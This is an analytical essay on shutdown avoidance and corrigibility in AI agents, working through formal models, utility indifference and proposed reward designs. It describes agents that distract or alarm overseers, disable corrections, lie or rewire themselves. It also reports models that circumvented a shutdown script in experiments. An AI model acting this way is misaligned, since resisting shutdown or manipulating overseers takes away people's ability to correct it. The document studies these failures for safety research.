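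But Grace grants that some odd preferences escape the pressure. A creature that values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on all other days is coherent and has no internal reason to change. Its owner may still want to change it. If the owner refuses to buy a red ball for \$13 and her AI then buys one for \$15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted money. Grace also doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and she observes that humans still fail the Allais test after hundreds of thousands of years.

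So the pressure makes an agent better at getting what it already wants, but doesn't shift its preferences from histories to states. Grace expects ordinary goals on the grounds that AI systems will probably start out caring about things like money, points and clicks. Training can also produce such goals. If reinforcement learning grades an agent on later outcomes, an agent that runs in circles gets worse grades, and training will tend to remove any preference for doing so. In that case, the grading has selected for preferences about outcomes before coherence arguments apply.

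Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, study a structural flaw they call "incoherence" in policies that come from asking a sequence-predicting model for behaviour that reaches a given goal. They prove that retraining such a model on its own actions reduces the flaw and increases the return. This supports Grace's idea that training can pull agents toward coherence, but it doesn't prove that training removes circular preferences, because "incoherence" here is a technical property of these policies.

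### Which goals favour staying alive?

*Instrumental convergence* is the tendency for the same means, such as staying switched on, to be useful for many different goals. The usual informal argument is that a robot can't fetch coffee, prove theorems or make money once it is switched off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, and that something that helps with one goal may hurt another. A means that is useful for most goals is therefore not necessarily useful for most agents, all things considered.

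Turner replaced the informal argument with a count. His agent looks through a webcam at a grid of black and white pixels and picks one pixel to flip at each step. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", meaning the image freezes and its later choices have no effect. If it flips any other pixel first, it can keep flipping pixels until the end.

Take a two-by-two grid of white pixels and an episode of four flips. Suppose first that the agent has an observation-history objective over the images. If the agent dies, only one sequence of images can follow. If it flips pixel 2, it has three flips left with four choices each. Each combination of choices produces a different sequence of images, so $4^3 = 64$ sequences can follow.

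Now take any utility function over these 65 histories and keep its list of 65 numbers, but deal them out to the histories in different ways. Turner calls the results permuted variants of the utility function. Start with any one deal and rotate the numbers one place at a time until each history has held each number once. The history in which the agent dies is strictly the best only when it holds a number higher than all the others, which happens in at most one of the 65 positions. The same is true for every other starting deal. So at least 64/65 of the variants, or about 98.5%, rate flipping pixel 2 at least as high as dying. With $n$ histories after survival and one after death, the share is at least

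$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

If the 65 numbers are all different, the share is exactly 64/65 and the preference is strict.

In a grid of 100 by 100 pixels with 50 flips, $n$ is $10{,}000^{49} = 10^{196}$, so at most about one variant in $10^{196}$ strictly favours dying. The argument also applies to a partial loss of control. Suppose flipping pixel 1 first leaves the agent able to flip only pixels 1 and 2 of the small grid. It then has $2^3 = 8$ possible histories, compared with 64 if it keeps full control, so at least $64/72 = 8/9$ of the variants weakly favour keeping full control.

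### The same grid with state-based rewards

For state-based rewards, Turner lets the agent stay in its last state forever and maximise its average reward per step. Rewards from the first four steps then have no effect on the average, so in practice this is a final-state objective. Dying leads to only one last state, a frozen image with one black pixel.

The surviving agent has eight possible last states, half of the 16 that Turner counts by including every possible image on four pixels. The agent must flip exactly one pixel at every step, which changes the number of black pixels by one. Four flips from an all-white image therefore leave an even number of black pixels: none (1 image), two (6 images) or four (1 image). The agent can reach all eight images after flipping pixel 2 first, so the guaranteed share is 8/9, or about 89%, not 16/17.

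The gap between the two types of objective grows quickly with the length of the episode. After 50 flips on the small grid, the agent can still reach only eight last images, but there are $4^{49}$, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$, image sequences after flipping pixel 2. Turner therefore describes convergence for state-based rewards as moderate, which is correct when there are few states. On the large grid with 50 flips, the agent can reach about $10^{133}$ different last images, so the share of rewards that strictly favour dying is still tiny.

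### Adding the actions

An action-observation-history objective can also score choices that have no effect. In Turner's model, a dead agent still picks a pixel at each of the three remaining steps. The image never changes, but there are $4^3 = 64$ different records of what the agent tried to do, the same number as for the surviving agent.

If each history after death is paired with one after survival and their utilities are swapped, every utility function that strictly favours dying becomes one that strictly favours survival, and vice versa. So exactly as many variants favour dying as favour survival. If the utilities are drawn at random, the best policy has no predictable pattern and looks like random twitching. Turner expected much the same in worlds with chance events but didn't prove it.

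| Input to the objective | Possible inputs after dying | Possible inputs after flipping pixel 2 | Permuted variants that weakly favour pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 1 | 64 | at least 64/65 |
| Last state only | 1 | 8 | at least 8/9 |
| All images and actions | 64 | 64 | at least 1/2 |

The world is the same in all three rows, but the objectives differ in how many of the agent's possible futures can receive different values. An objective based only on images assigns one value to all the futures in which the agent dies, so survival has 64 chances of a high value and death has only one. An objective based only on the last state also merges many of the futures in which the agent survives, which weakens survival's advantage. Recording the actions lets the futures in which the agent dies receive different values, which removes the advantage entirely. A designer could get the same result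 by printing the agent's last choice in the corner of each image.

The bottom row therefore depends on Turner's assumption that a dead agent keeps making choices and the objective keeps scoring them. But a robot whose owner has cut its power sends no commands. If the record after death contains only blanks, there is one possible record after death and 64 after survival, so the share goes back up to 64/65. An objective over actions and observations removes the pull towards survival only if the choices after shutdown are as varied, and count for as much, as the choices before it.

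### What the count leaves out

Chess offers a rough check on the idea outside the pixel grid. Even when a chess program scores positions at random, searching more moves ahead makes it beat versions that search fewer, and the deeper program tends to choose moves that give its pieces more freedom. This is because a branch with more positions at the end is more likely to contain the highest random score, just as 64 histories are more likely than one to contain the highest utility.

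However, random scores are a poor model of the objectives designers write. Turner's theorem counts permutations of utility functions without assigning them probabilities. The 64/65 becomes a probability only under an added assumption, such as that all permutations are equally likely. Most permutations of a sensible objective are very strange. If the original gives one point for each black pixel in the last image, a typical permutation gives equal scores to images that have nothing in common.

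One alternative, which ofer also suggested in the dispute over unrolling, is to give more weight to simple utility functions. Under a *Kolmogorov prior*, a function whose shortest program has $K$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-K}$. Readers of Turner's result discussed whether it survives this change. Suppose a $K$-bit utility function favours dying and has $N$ permuted variants that favour survival. One can write a program for each variant by taking the original program, adding $c$ bits that describe the environment and how to search for suitable permutations, and adding $\log_2 N$ bits to select one of them. Together, the $N$ variants are then sure of a weight of about

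$$N \cdot 2^{-(K + c + \log_2 N)} = 2^{-c} \cdot 2^{-K}.$$

The large number $N$ cancels out, leaving only a guarantee that the variants weigh at least $2^{-c}$ times as much as the original. This is almost no guarantee, because ofer pointed out that $c$ would be far more than 100 bits even for a very simple environment. The variants may weigh more, because some could have shorter programs, but the argument doesn't show that they do.

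Simple objectives can favor either staying alive or dying. An agent that wants as many black pixels as possible at the end should stay alive, while one that wants the picture to stay the same should die at once, because a living agent has to flip a pixel at every step. For objectives that include actions, Turner argued that taking simplicity into account changes the numbers but not the conclusion, because short programs can reward any action at any step.

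Turner listed other limits of the theorems. They assume an optimal agent, or a nearly optimal one whose allowed shortfall may be extremely small. They concern control over what happens in the model and don't directly show that an agent would seek money or social influence.

In May 2023 Turner went further and added a note calling the result correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the analysis treats a reward function as the agent's goal. In actual reinforcement learning, reward mostly serves to compute updates to a network, and the resulting policy is not optimal for that reward. Turner recommended later work that doesn't assume optimality and studies how decision-makers respond when somebody changes their parameters. If Turner is right, the three-way result still shows how an objective's input affects an ideal maximiser, but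 forecasting what trained systems will do requires some account of what training produces.

### From counting utilities to trained agents

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proposed such an account in 2023. As Thorstad restates it, the agent has learned some state-based reward function that makes its behaviour optimal in all the states it visited in training. Many reward functions do this, because training does not constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited. The agent then enters a new state, where one action leads to permanent shutdown and the others lead to other states it has never seen. These include a *recurrent state*, one to which some policy is sure to return.

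The proof swaps the rewards of the shutdown state and the recurrent state. Training covered neither, so the swapped reward function fits the training data as well as the original did. Suppose the original gives 1 per step for being shut down and 0 per step in the recurrent state, where the agent can remain for as long as it likes. Getting there takes it through two other states that cost 3 each. The agent should choose shutdown. After the swap, shutdown earns 0 and going to the recurrent state earns

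$$-3 - 3\gamma + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ this is $-4$, and shutdown is still better. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is $2.4$, so the agent should avoid shutdown. The theorem therefore requires a discount factor close enough to 1, which makes what the agent loses on the journey small compared with the rewards that follow.

The swap argument works only if the agent can stay in the recurrent state, or if the other states in its loop aren't much worse. Suppose the agent can be in the recurrent state only every other step and earns nothing in between. If shutdown is worth 10 per step and the recurrent state 9, swapping the two values gives shutdown 9 per step, while the loop averages 5. Shutdown is still the best choice at any high discount factor.

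With several such states, the count resembles Turner's. If the agent can settle in any of ten states besides shutdown and values the distant future enough, shutdown is strictly the best choice only if its state has the highest of the eleven rewards. That happens in at most one in eleven of the possible ways to assign the rewards to the states. To turn this count into a forecast, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of the reward functions that fit its training.

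Thorstad rejects that assumption. If you came across somebody's pet albino snake unattended, you could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Even if you had never been in this situation, the number of bad options would hardly affect the chance that you walked away, because what you have learned about theft and snakes would still apply. An agent whose reward for each new state was independent of everything it had learned would be no more likely to walk away than to steal the snake. Thorstad argues that current AI systems, by contrast, represent general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour some requests to shut down may honour a new one.

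This is a strong objection to equal weights, and the theorem yields no probability without them. But it doesn't settle which habits a model will carry over from training. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks might carry that habit into the new state as readily as a habit of obeying. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more could make systems safer. That would be a reason to examine the content of training, which the theorem doesn't address. Krakovna and Kramar also didn't argue that situations like the one in their theorem are common, or that an agent in one would cause a catastrophe.

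Experiments on language models show both habits. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), which Thorstad discusses, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else. Newer models have since replaced all three. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions also explained that the way to shut down was to ask for the next problem.

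## Can willingness to be corrected be a preference about final states?

An objective over final states can make an agent accept correction only in trivial or carefully arranged cases. If the final state doesn't show whether a correction took place, an agent that accepts every correction can't have any other goal. If the final state does show it, the agent may have a reason to provoke corrections. This proof doesn't apply to objectives over histories, but an agent with such an objective may still look for ways to influence its owner, including ways the designer didn't foresee.

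### Five requirements for an off switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its standard form at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off and does not manipulate or deceive them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new systems. For an agent with a shutdown button, they turn this into five requirements on its utility function $U$:

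1. $U$ must give the agent a reason to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. $U$ must not give it a reason to prevent the press.
3. $U$ must not give it a reason to press the button itself or cause somebody else to.
4. $U$ must give it a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise $U_N$, the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt to specify their goals.

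The second and third requirements are hard to meet together. In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent takes an action $a_1$, observes $o$, which shows whether somebody pressed the button, and takes a final action $a_2$. If nobody pressed it, the agent gets $U_N$. If somebody did, the agent gets $c$ for shutting down and less for anything else.

Suppose the agent's normal first action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent could distract the programmers, which costs 1 and lowers the chance to 10%. It could also alarm them, which costs 1 and raises the chance to 90%. Its expected utility depends on $c$:

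| Utility of shutting down after a press | Normal action | Distract | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 0$ | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| $c = 10$ | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| $c = 20$ | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With $c = 0$ the agent distracts the programmers, and with $c = 20$ it alarms them. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent prefers any action that gives up some utility to make a press less likely if $c is low enough, and any that does so to make a press more likely if $c$ is high enough. In this example, the agent does neither when $c$ is between 7.75 and 10.25. If distracting or alarming the programmers gave up only 0.01 utility, this safe range would shrink to between about 9.98 and 10.00. The designer therefore has to set $c$ almost exactly equal to what the agent would get without a press, which is the idea behind utility indifference.

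The utility in this model, $U(a_1, o, a_2)$, is a function of the complete history, including the agent's actions. An objective can therefore take the whole history as input and still fail the second or third requirement.

### Three places and a correction

In *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern), Turner examines objectives that score only the final state. In one example, an agent starts at B, the middle of three places A, B and C, and gets a reward for where it is after ten steps. Its owner is about to correct it. If it lets her, it must follow a new policy that takes it to A, whatever its preference. It can instead take a "disable" action, which prevents the correction and lets it go wherever it likes. Turner calls the agent *weakly corrigible* if at least one of its best policies allows the correction, and *strictly corrigible* if all of them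 do.

Suppose the reward depends only on the place. An agent that disables the correction can still walk to A, so strict corrigibility requires

$$R(A) > \max\{R(A), R(B), R(C)\},$$

which is impossible. Weak corrigibility replaces $>$ with $\ge$, so A must already be one of the agent's favourite places. In other words, the owner can send the agent only where it already wanted to go. If the three rewards all differ, this holds for one in three of the ways to assign them to the places.

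An owner who is still working out what she wants also needs the agent to accept a correction to B or C. Weak corrigibility to all three places requires each to be at least as good as the others, so $R(A) = R(B) = R(C)$. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so the fifth requirement is not met at all.

Now let the final state record whether the owner corrected the agent or the agent disabled the correction. This is state augmentation with one extra bit. Strict corrigibility to all three corrections becomes possible if every corrected state is better than every disabled one:

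$$\min\{R(A_{\text{cor}}), R(B_{\text{cor}}), R(C_{\text{cor}})\} > \max\{R(A_{\text{dis}}), R(B_{\text{dis}}), R(C_{\text{dis}})\}.$$

A reward of 1 for corrected states and 0 for all others meets this condition. But if the owner would otherwise leave the agent alone, it will manipulate her into correcting it, which violates the third requirement.

A commenter on Turner's post pointed out that the model has no final state for an agent that left the correction possible but never received one. If such states are added, the designer can rank disabling the correction last and balance the value of being corrected against that of being left alone. For example, an agent left alone might get 10 at its favourite place, a corrected agent might get 10 wherever the owner sends it, and an agent that disabled the correction might get 0. The agent would then keep the correction possible without caring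 whether the owner used it. As with the shutdown button, this works only if the designer gets the balance right.

Even a perfect balance leaves manipulation tied for best. In the same commenter's example, the human is going to change his mind and correct the agent at step two. The agent could instead manipulate him into doing so at step one, then erase his memory of it. Both end in the same state, so they score the same under every final-state objective and the agent may choose either, whereas a corrigible agent should refuse to manipulate him.

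Repeated corrections cause another problem. Imagine a hallway with a switch that tells the agent to go right (R) or left (L), and let $u(x, R)$ be the utility of ending at position $x$ with the switch set to R. An obedient agent should prefer $x+1$ to $x$ under R and the reverse under L. It should also be indifferent to the switch itself, so that it has no reason to hold it or flip it. But then

$$u(x{+}1, R) > u(x, R) = u(x, L) > u(x{+}1, L) = u(x{+}1, R),$$

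so $u(x{+}1, R)$ would have to be greater than itself. The commenters who raised this example noted one way out, which is for the agent to rewrite its utility function after every correction.

Turner claimed this result only for one environment with a reward at the last step. The proof that the reward must be constant also assumes that the agent can still reach every place after disabling the correction. If disabling it took so long that C was out of reach, the agent could value C above the other two and still be weakly corrigible to all three corrections, though it still could not be strictly corrigible to A.

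### Forbidding the disabling action

Holtman, whose factory agent appeared earlier, replied to Turner that the proof covers only objectives that score the final state. In his view, corrigibility ranks the methods an agent uses and not the states it reaches. An ordinary Markov reward applies to every transition and can penalise disabling when it happens. In the comments, Turner passed on a reader's objective that does this with a score for the whole history, including actions:

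$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the agent ever takes "disable"}, \\ R(s_T) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $R$ is always positive. The agent never disables the correction, and it gets no bonus for being corrected. Turner had already called a penalty of this kind a "hacky prohibition" and not a deep solution. Holtman answered that the proof shows designers may need such prohibitions.

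Holtman is right about the scope of the proof, but a small change to the example shows why Turner was dissatisfied. Suppose $R$ is 10 at C and 1 at A, and the owner is about to send the agent to A. The formula stops the agent from disabling the correction, but the agent would still gain 9 if she changed her mind. Turner's environment gives it no other way to get that gain. If the agent could also falsely tell her that A was on fire, it would do so, because the formula penalises only disabling the correction. If the designer adds a penalty for lying, the agent's best option may be a true but misleading remark.

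Soares and colleagues argue against penalties in general. An agent that expects its programmers to change its utility function has a reason to make them believe it already has the one they intended. A penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for exotic ways to influence their beliefs without meeting the definition of "deception". Soares and colleagues consider it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is likely to fail. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a bread-burning toaster by installing a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil.

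This objection applies when some other part of the objective rewards the agent for avoiding correction, as the 9 points do in the example. If the designer removed that reward, the agent would have no reason to look for ways to avoid correction. The objection also depends on the agent being able to find options that the designer overlooked. A complete list of forbidden commands may be enough for a program with only four possible commands, but it won't be enough for an agent that can talk to people and write software.

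Turner was more interested in rewards that depend on how the environment works. One example is attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve, compared with doing nothing. In his environment, this penalty adapts to whichever correction the owner has planned, which no fixed ranking of final states can do.

### "The humans will remain in control"

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes proposes adding a broad concept to the objective instead of a list of forbidden actions. His example is a paperclip-making AI that considers many possible plans and scores each one on how well it matches "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and how well it matches "the humans will remain in control". The AI then combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both.

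A preference for humans to *end up* in control is about a future state of the world, while a preference for them to *remain* in control is also about what happens along the way. An AI with only the first preference could take control away from humans and return it much later. That plan would be a poor match for "remain in control".

A designer could penalise a temporary takeover without scoring whole histories, by using a state-based reward that subtracts a point for every state in which humans lack control. But the state would have to include whatever determines whether an intervention would work, such as the wire behind an off switch.

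Byrnes expects an AI of this kind to keep its objective when it modifies itself, since a plan to stop being corrigible would score badly on keeping humans in control. He concedes that an AI that cares only about paperclips would make more of them, but considers an AI with both kinds of preference capable enough for the work that matters. He cites people as evidence, since they have both kinds and still invented rocket engines.

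A weighted average may be too weak to protect human control, though. Suppose plan 1 scores 0.6 for paperclips and 1.0 for human control, and plan 2 scores 1.0 and 0.7. With equal weights, plan 2 scores higher, 0.85 to 0.80, even though the humans lose some control. Multiplying the scores also favours plan 2, by 0.7 to 0.6. Rejecting every plan with a control score below 0.95 would leave plan 1. The safety of the proposal depends on which rule is used, but Byrnes says only that it could be more complicated than an average.

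Byrnes also suggested that earlier work failed because researchers looked for a utility function over future states. He accepted a reader's correction that the utility functions in the MIRI papers are defined over histories, and admitted he hadn't read the paper on utility indifference. So a restriction to final states can't explain the failures in the MIRI model.

Critics also object that the proposal has no formula for "the humans will remain in control", so nobody can check whether a powerful optimiser would find a plan that matches the concept but defeats its purpose. Byrnes replies that people recognise extended activities such as "going to the football game" without a formula, and that an AI could learn similar concepts. He considers it an important open question what happens when a concept breaks down in unfamiliar situations. His argument is a reason to keep studying mixed preferences,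 but it doesn't show that any particular mixture is safe.

### What did Yudkowsky mean?

Byrnes returned to the subject in June 2025 in *Foom & Doom 2*, which lists three apparent disagreements with Yudkowsky. One is about consequentialist preferences, by which Byrnes again means preferences about future states. He wrote that Yudkowsky and some others seemed to expect superintelligent AI to have only such preferences, at least as a strong default.

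In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 2*, one commenter called this a misreading. Yudkowsky's introduction to expected utility, the source of the pizza example, allows a person to prefer some apples to others and says that valuing the emotions one feels while deciding is not mathematically improper. A second commenter again brought up MIRI's history-based utilities. Byrnes replied with Shah's point that coherence alone excludes no behaviour. He tentatively guessed that Yudkowsky would agree if asked but hadn't applied the point to the rest of his thinking. Byrnes remained unconvinced but added a note that he might be misreading Yudkowsky. The quoted passages show that Yudkowsky's essay allows preferences about more than future states, but they don't show what he expects real AI systems to care about.

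On the fourth requirement, which concerns successors, the first commenter argued that an AI that objects only to committing murder *itself* might build a successor without that objection, whereas an AI that wants more people to live will build successors that want the same. An AI with a rule about its own conduct will also look for ways to meet all its goals without breaking the rule, and it will treat what its owner might call loopholes as good plans.

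Byrnes replied that a preference can be about more than the distant future without being about the agent's own conduct. An AI that wants a person to hold power *eventually* might imprison him somewhere safe, gather power for itself and hand it over later. An AI that wants him to hold power *continuously* would not do this, and would want its successors to protect his power too. This answers the point about successors, but the designer still has to define "power" well enough that the plans the AI considers good are also good for the person.

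### Does it matter why the owner pressed the button?

A history can show that the owner pressed the button and the agent shut down, but corrigibility may also depend on why she pressed it. In the comments on *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes tried ranking three histories from best to worst: he doesn't press the switch, he presses it and the AI turns off, and he presses it and the AI stays on. A commenter replied that an AI with this ranking has a reason to manipulate him into not pressing. The ranking rewards a shutdown that coincides with the press, but he wants his attempt to press the switch to *cause* the shutdown.

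Byrnes then suggested ranking complete histories of the universe, which would show any manipulation and even what the AI's algorithm was trying to do. The commenter thought this created a self-reference problem. Suppose the best history contains an AI that runs a simple strategy such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. An AI that selects tit-for-tat after searching many strategies is a different program, so it can't bring about that history.

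Some manipulation can't be detected from a history that omits the AI's reasoning. Suppose a robot tells its owner it is raining, and she then cancels an errand and switches the robot off. One version of the robot reports rain whenever it rains, while another reports it only when the news will make her press the switch. On this day, the words, the weather and the press are the same for both versions, so a score for the history can't distinguish them. The same is true of any two policies that differ only in situations that never arise. A commenter on Turner's post likewise wrote that corrigibility depends on the reasons for a trajectory as well as the trajectory itself. An objective could distinguish the two versions by scoring what the robot would have said if the news had made no difference to whether she pressed the switch, but it would then be counterfactual-dependent.

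### A no-go theorem for a single reward

Aran Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, concludes that no single reward can satisfy all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind. His agent doesn't see the full state and acts on a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. He makes three assumptions:

- The agent can switch itself off, after which it gets a reward of 0 forever.
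- It can "rewire" itself, which permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant $\bar r$ more than twice as high as any ordinary reward.
- Some states that humans consider catastrophic have positive rewards.

Suppose the highest ordinary reward is 1, $\bar r = 3$ and the discount factor is 0.9. Nayebi first observes that the agent won't switch itself off if continuing is worth more than 0. Next, rewiring is worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$, while ordinary rewards add up to at most 10, so the agent rewires itself if it can. Finally, Nayebi places a resource worth $\bar r/2 = 1.5$ per step behind a catastrophic state, and the agent goes through the catastrophe to reach it.

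Nayebi then extends the theorem to environments that depend on the full history of actions and observations. The proof uses only the rewards that follow a shutdown or a rewiring, so he can replace the belief with the history and keep every inequality. The extension also keeps the theorem's assumptions, which exclude some of the objectives designers have proposed, so it does not show that scoring histories never helps.

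Holtman's factory agent, for example, loses points for petrol cars it makes after somebody has pressed the stop button. Shutting down scores 0, which is then better than making more of them, so the first step of the proof fails whether the designer records the press in a history or in the state. The first step also concerns an agent that chooses to switch itself off. An agent can decline to do that unprompted and still meet the third requirement, so a proof of disobedience must include somebody who asks for a shutdown.

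The rewiring step assumes that the agent values the new rewards as much as the old ones. Soares and colleagues expect a utility maximiser normally to resist changes to its utility function, because it judges them by the function it has now. An agent would be tempted to rewire itself if it pursued whatever reward signal it will receive, but not if it evaluated the future with its present objective. An agent that can rewire itself would also avoid going through a catastrophe, since a reward of 3 per step is better than 1.5. The last step of the proof therefore needs an environment where the agent cannot rewire itself.

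The theorem is best read as a warning about reward functions that contain errors, encourage tampering and give no value to obedience. It can't rule out all single reward functions, because the parts of Nayebi's own solution add up to a single reward function.

### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi's assistant has five utilities in *lexicographic* order, meaning that a lower one matters only when the higher ones are tied. The utilities score a history that contains the true state, the human's and the assistant's observations, the assistant's message and action, and the human's reply. In a single round, the assistant can act without permission, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off.

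| Utility | Score | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | the assistant's action |
| Switch access | minus any change in the expected chance that the off switch works | a comparison with a baseline |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | the messages, the state and the assistant's observation |
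| Caution | minus the average change in a set of other measures | a comparison with a baseline |
| Task | the ordinary usefulness of the result | the state, the action and the reply |

The deference score needs the action as input. If the assistant's objective depended only on the final state, it would score an approved action and an unapproved one the same whenever they led to the same state.

In 2025 Nayebi compared the switch with its expected condition at an earlier moment, before the assistant's move. The version published in February 2026 instead uses a counterfactual baseline, the condition the switch would have been in if the assistant had done nothing during that step. If the switch's battery runs out by itself, the first version penalises the assistant and the second doesn't.

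Nayebi implements the order of priority with a weighted sum of the utilities. With a task utility between −1 and 1 and suitable caution scores, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet his conditions for a single round. An assistant that waits then scores at least $10 - 6 - 5 - 1 = -2$, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at the task. One that acts without approval scores at most $-10 + 6 + 1 = -3$, so waiting is always better. If the task utility could range from −3 to 3, the two bounds would be −4 and −1, and this proof would no longer work. The guarantee therefore requires known upper and lower limits on the task utility.

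Unlike the prohibition in Turner's example, this gives the agent a positive score for one permitted move, so the designer doesn't have to list every forbidden one. The agent can still choose what to say while it waits, and a true but misleading message passes the truthfulness test. Nayebi relies on the caution score to block such a message if it leads towards irreversible outcomes, so the result depends on which measures the designer includes. Obedience also doesn't guarantee a good result. In one of Nayebi's examples, carrying out the task is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but a careless human always approves the task, so a fully corrigible agent carries it out even though shutting down would be less harmful.

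### More than one round

Over many rounds, the proof has to show that disobeying now can't pay off later. It requires each safety margin, the least that a violation costs in one round, to exceed

$$\frac{2 B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the safety weights and the largest weighted task utility. Nayebi notes that increasing the deference weight can achieve this for the deference margin only if $\gamma$ is below 1/2. For higher values he recommends clipping the rewards, which means capping their size. But applying the same cap to every round also limits what a violation can cost in the present one, so the condition still fails.

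The conditions are stricter in combination. The caution margin is smaller than the caution weight $\alpha_4$, and the required order and gaps make $B_{\max}$ greater than $4.5\,\alpha_4$. So the condition can hold only if $1 > 9\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which means the discount factor $\gamma$ must be below $1/10$. Such an agent gives a reward two steps away less than 1% of its full weight. With a higher $\gamma$, the agent may still behave well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

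A simple case shows how it could go wrong. Suppose a switched-off agent earns no more points for deference, and an inspector will switch the agent off today if it asks for approval, but will never come back. Counting only deference, in units of its weight, asking earns 1 today and nothing afterwards. Acting without approval today and asking every day from then on earns

$$-1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = -1 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

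This is 0 when $\gamma = 0.5$, so the agent should ask, and 8 when $\gamma = 0.9$, so it should avoid the inspector. The break-even point is $\gamma = 2/3$. A reward for deferring in every round can therefore give the agent a reason to stay switched on.

To meet the fourth requirement, Nayebi specifies that every new agent inherits the five utilities unchanged. If an attacker modifies one of them, no general procedure can decide whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a procedure would also solve the *halting problem*, the provably unsolvable task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. However, a randomised algorithm can efficiently check whether the agent will violate corrigibility within a fixed number of steps.

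## Why does utility indifference need to know the path taken?

*Utility indifference* is a method for removing an agent's reasons to prevent or cause its own shutdown. When somebody presses the off switch, the agent receives compensation equal to what it could have expected to gain by continuing. That amount depends on what the agent has done so far, so an objective that scores only the final state usually can't provide it. It also depends on what would have happened if nobody had pressed the switch, and this counterfactual dependence leads to several of the method's known failures.

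### From a detonator to an off switch

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. A clever AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before defecting. But if it valued being blown up as highly as defecting successfully, this extra step would only add ways for the plan to fail, so it would defect with the explosives still in place.

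Armstrong ties the explosion to a chance event $X$, such as a quantum measurement, with $X = 1$ meaning that the explosives go off. He sorts all possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to $X$, including everything the AI has done. Each group $E$ splits into $E_1$, where the explosion happens, and $E_0$, where it doesn't. The new utility $v$ equals the old utility $u$ in $E_0$, and in $E_1$ it is

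$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0),$$

where $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ are the average utilities of the two halves. Suppose an explosion is always worth 0, and the AI expects 100 without one after a first history and 30 after a second. The correction then adds 100 to the explosion in the first group and 30 in the second. Within each group the two results are equally good on average, so the AI makes the same decisions before $X$ whatever the probability of an explosion. The designer needs access to $u$ but doesn't have to understand it. Armstrong warned that a self-improving AI might still undermine the scheme, for instance by placing more value on defecting in worlds where $X$ never takes place.

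A quantum measurement has a fixed probability, but an agent can influence whether its programmers press a button. Soares and colleagues adapted the method to their three-step model, with its first action $a_1$, observation $o$ and final action $a_2$. Their utility function is

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if nobody pressed the button,} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody did.} \end{cases}$$

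Here $U_N$ is the normal objective and $U_S$ scores how well the agent shuts down. The correction is

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a_1].$$

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so the agent neither gains nor loses from a press. Since $f$ doesn't depend on $a_2$, it can't affect what the agent does after a press, and the agent still shuts down.

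### One compensation for every path

When the agent acts more than once before the button is pressed, a correction based on the first action is no longer enough. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent may start out indifferent but then win the lottery, which gives it more to lose from a shutdown. If it suffers a loss instead, it may want somebody to press the button. In longer episodes, $f$ therefore needs a value for every partial history.

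This example shows what happens if the compensation can't depend on the path. Shutting down is worth 0, and the designer has fixed the compensation at 7. One agent's first action made continuing worth 10, and another's made it worth 4. As in the previous section's example, the chance of a press is 50% by default, 10% if the agent distracts the programmers and 90% if it alarms them. Either kind of interference lowers the value of continuing by 1.

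| Value of continuing | Compensation | Normal action | Distract | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | always 7 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| 4 | always 7 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
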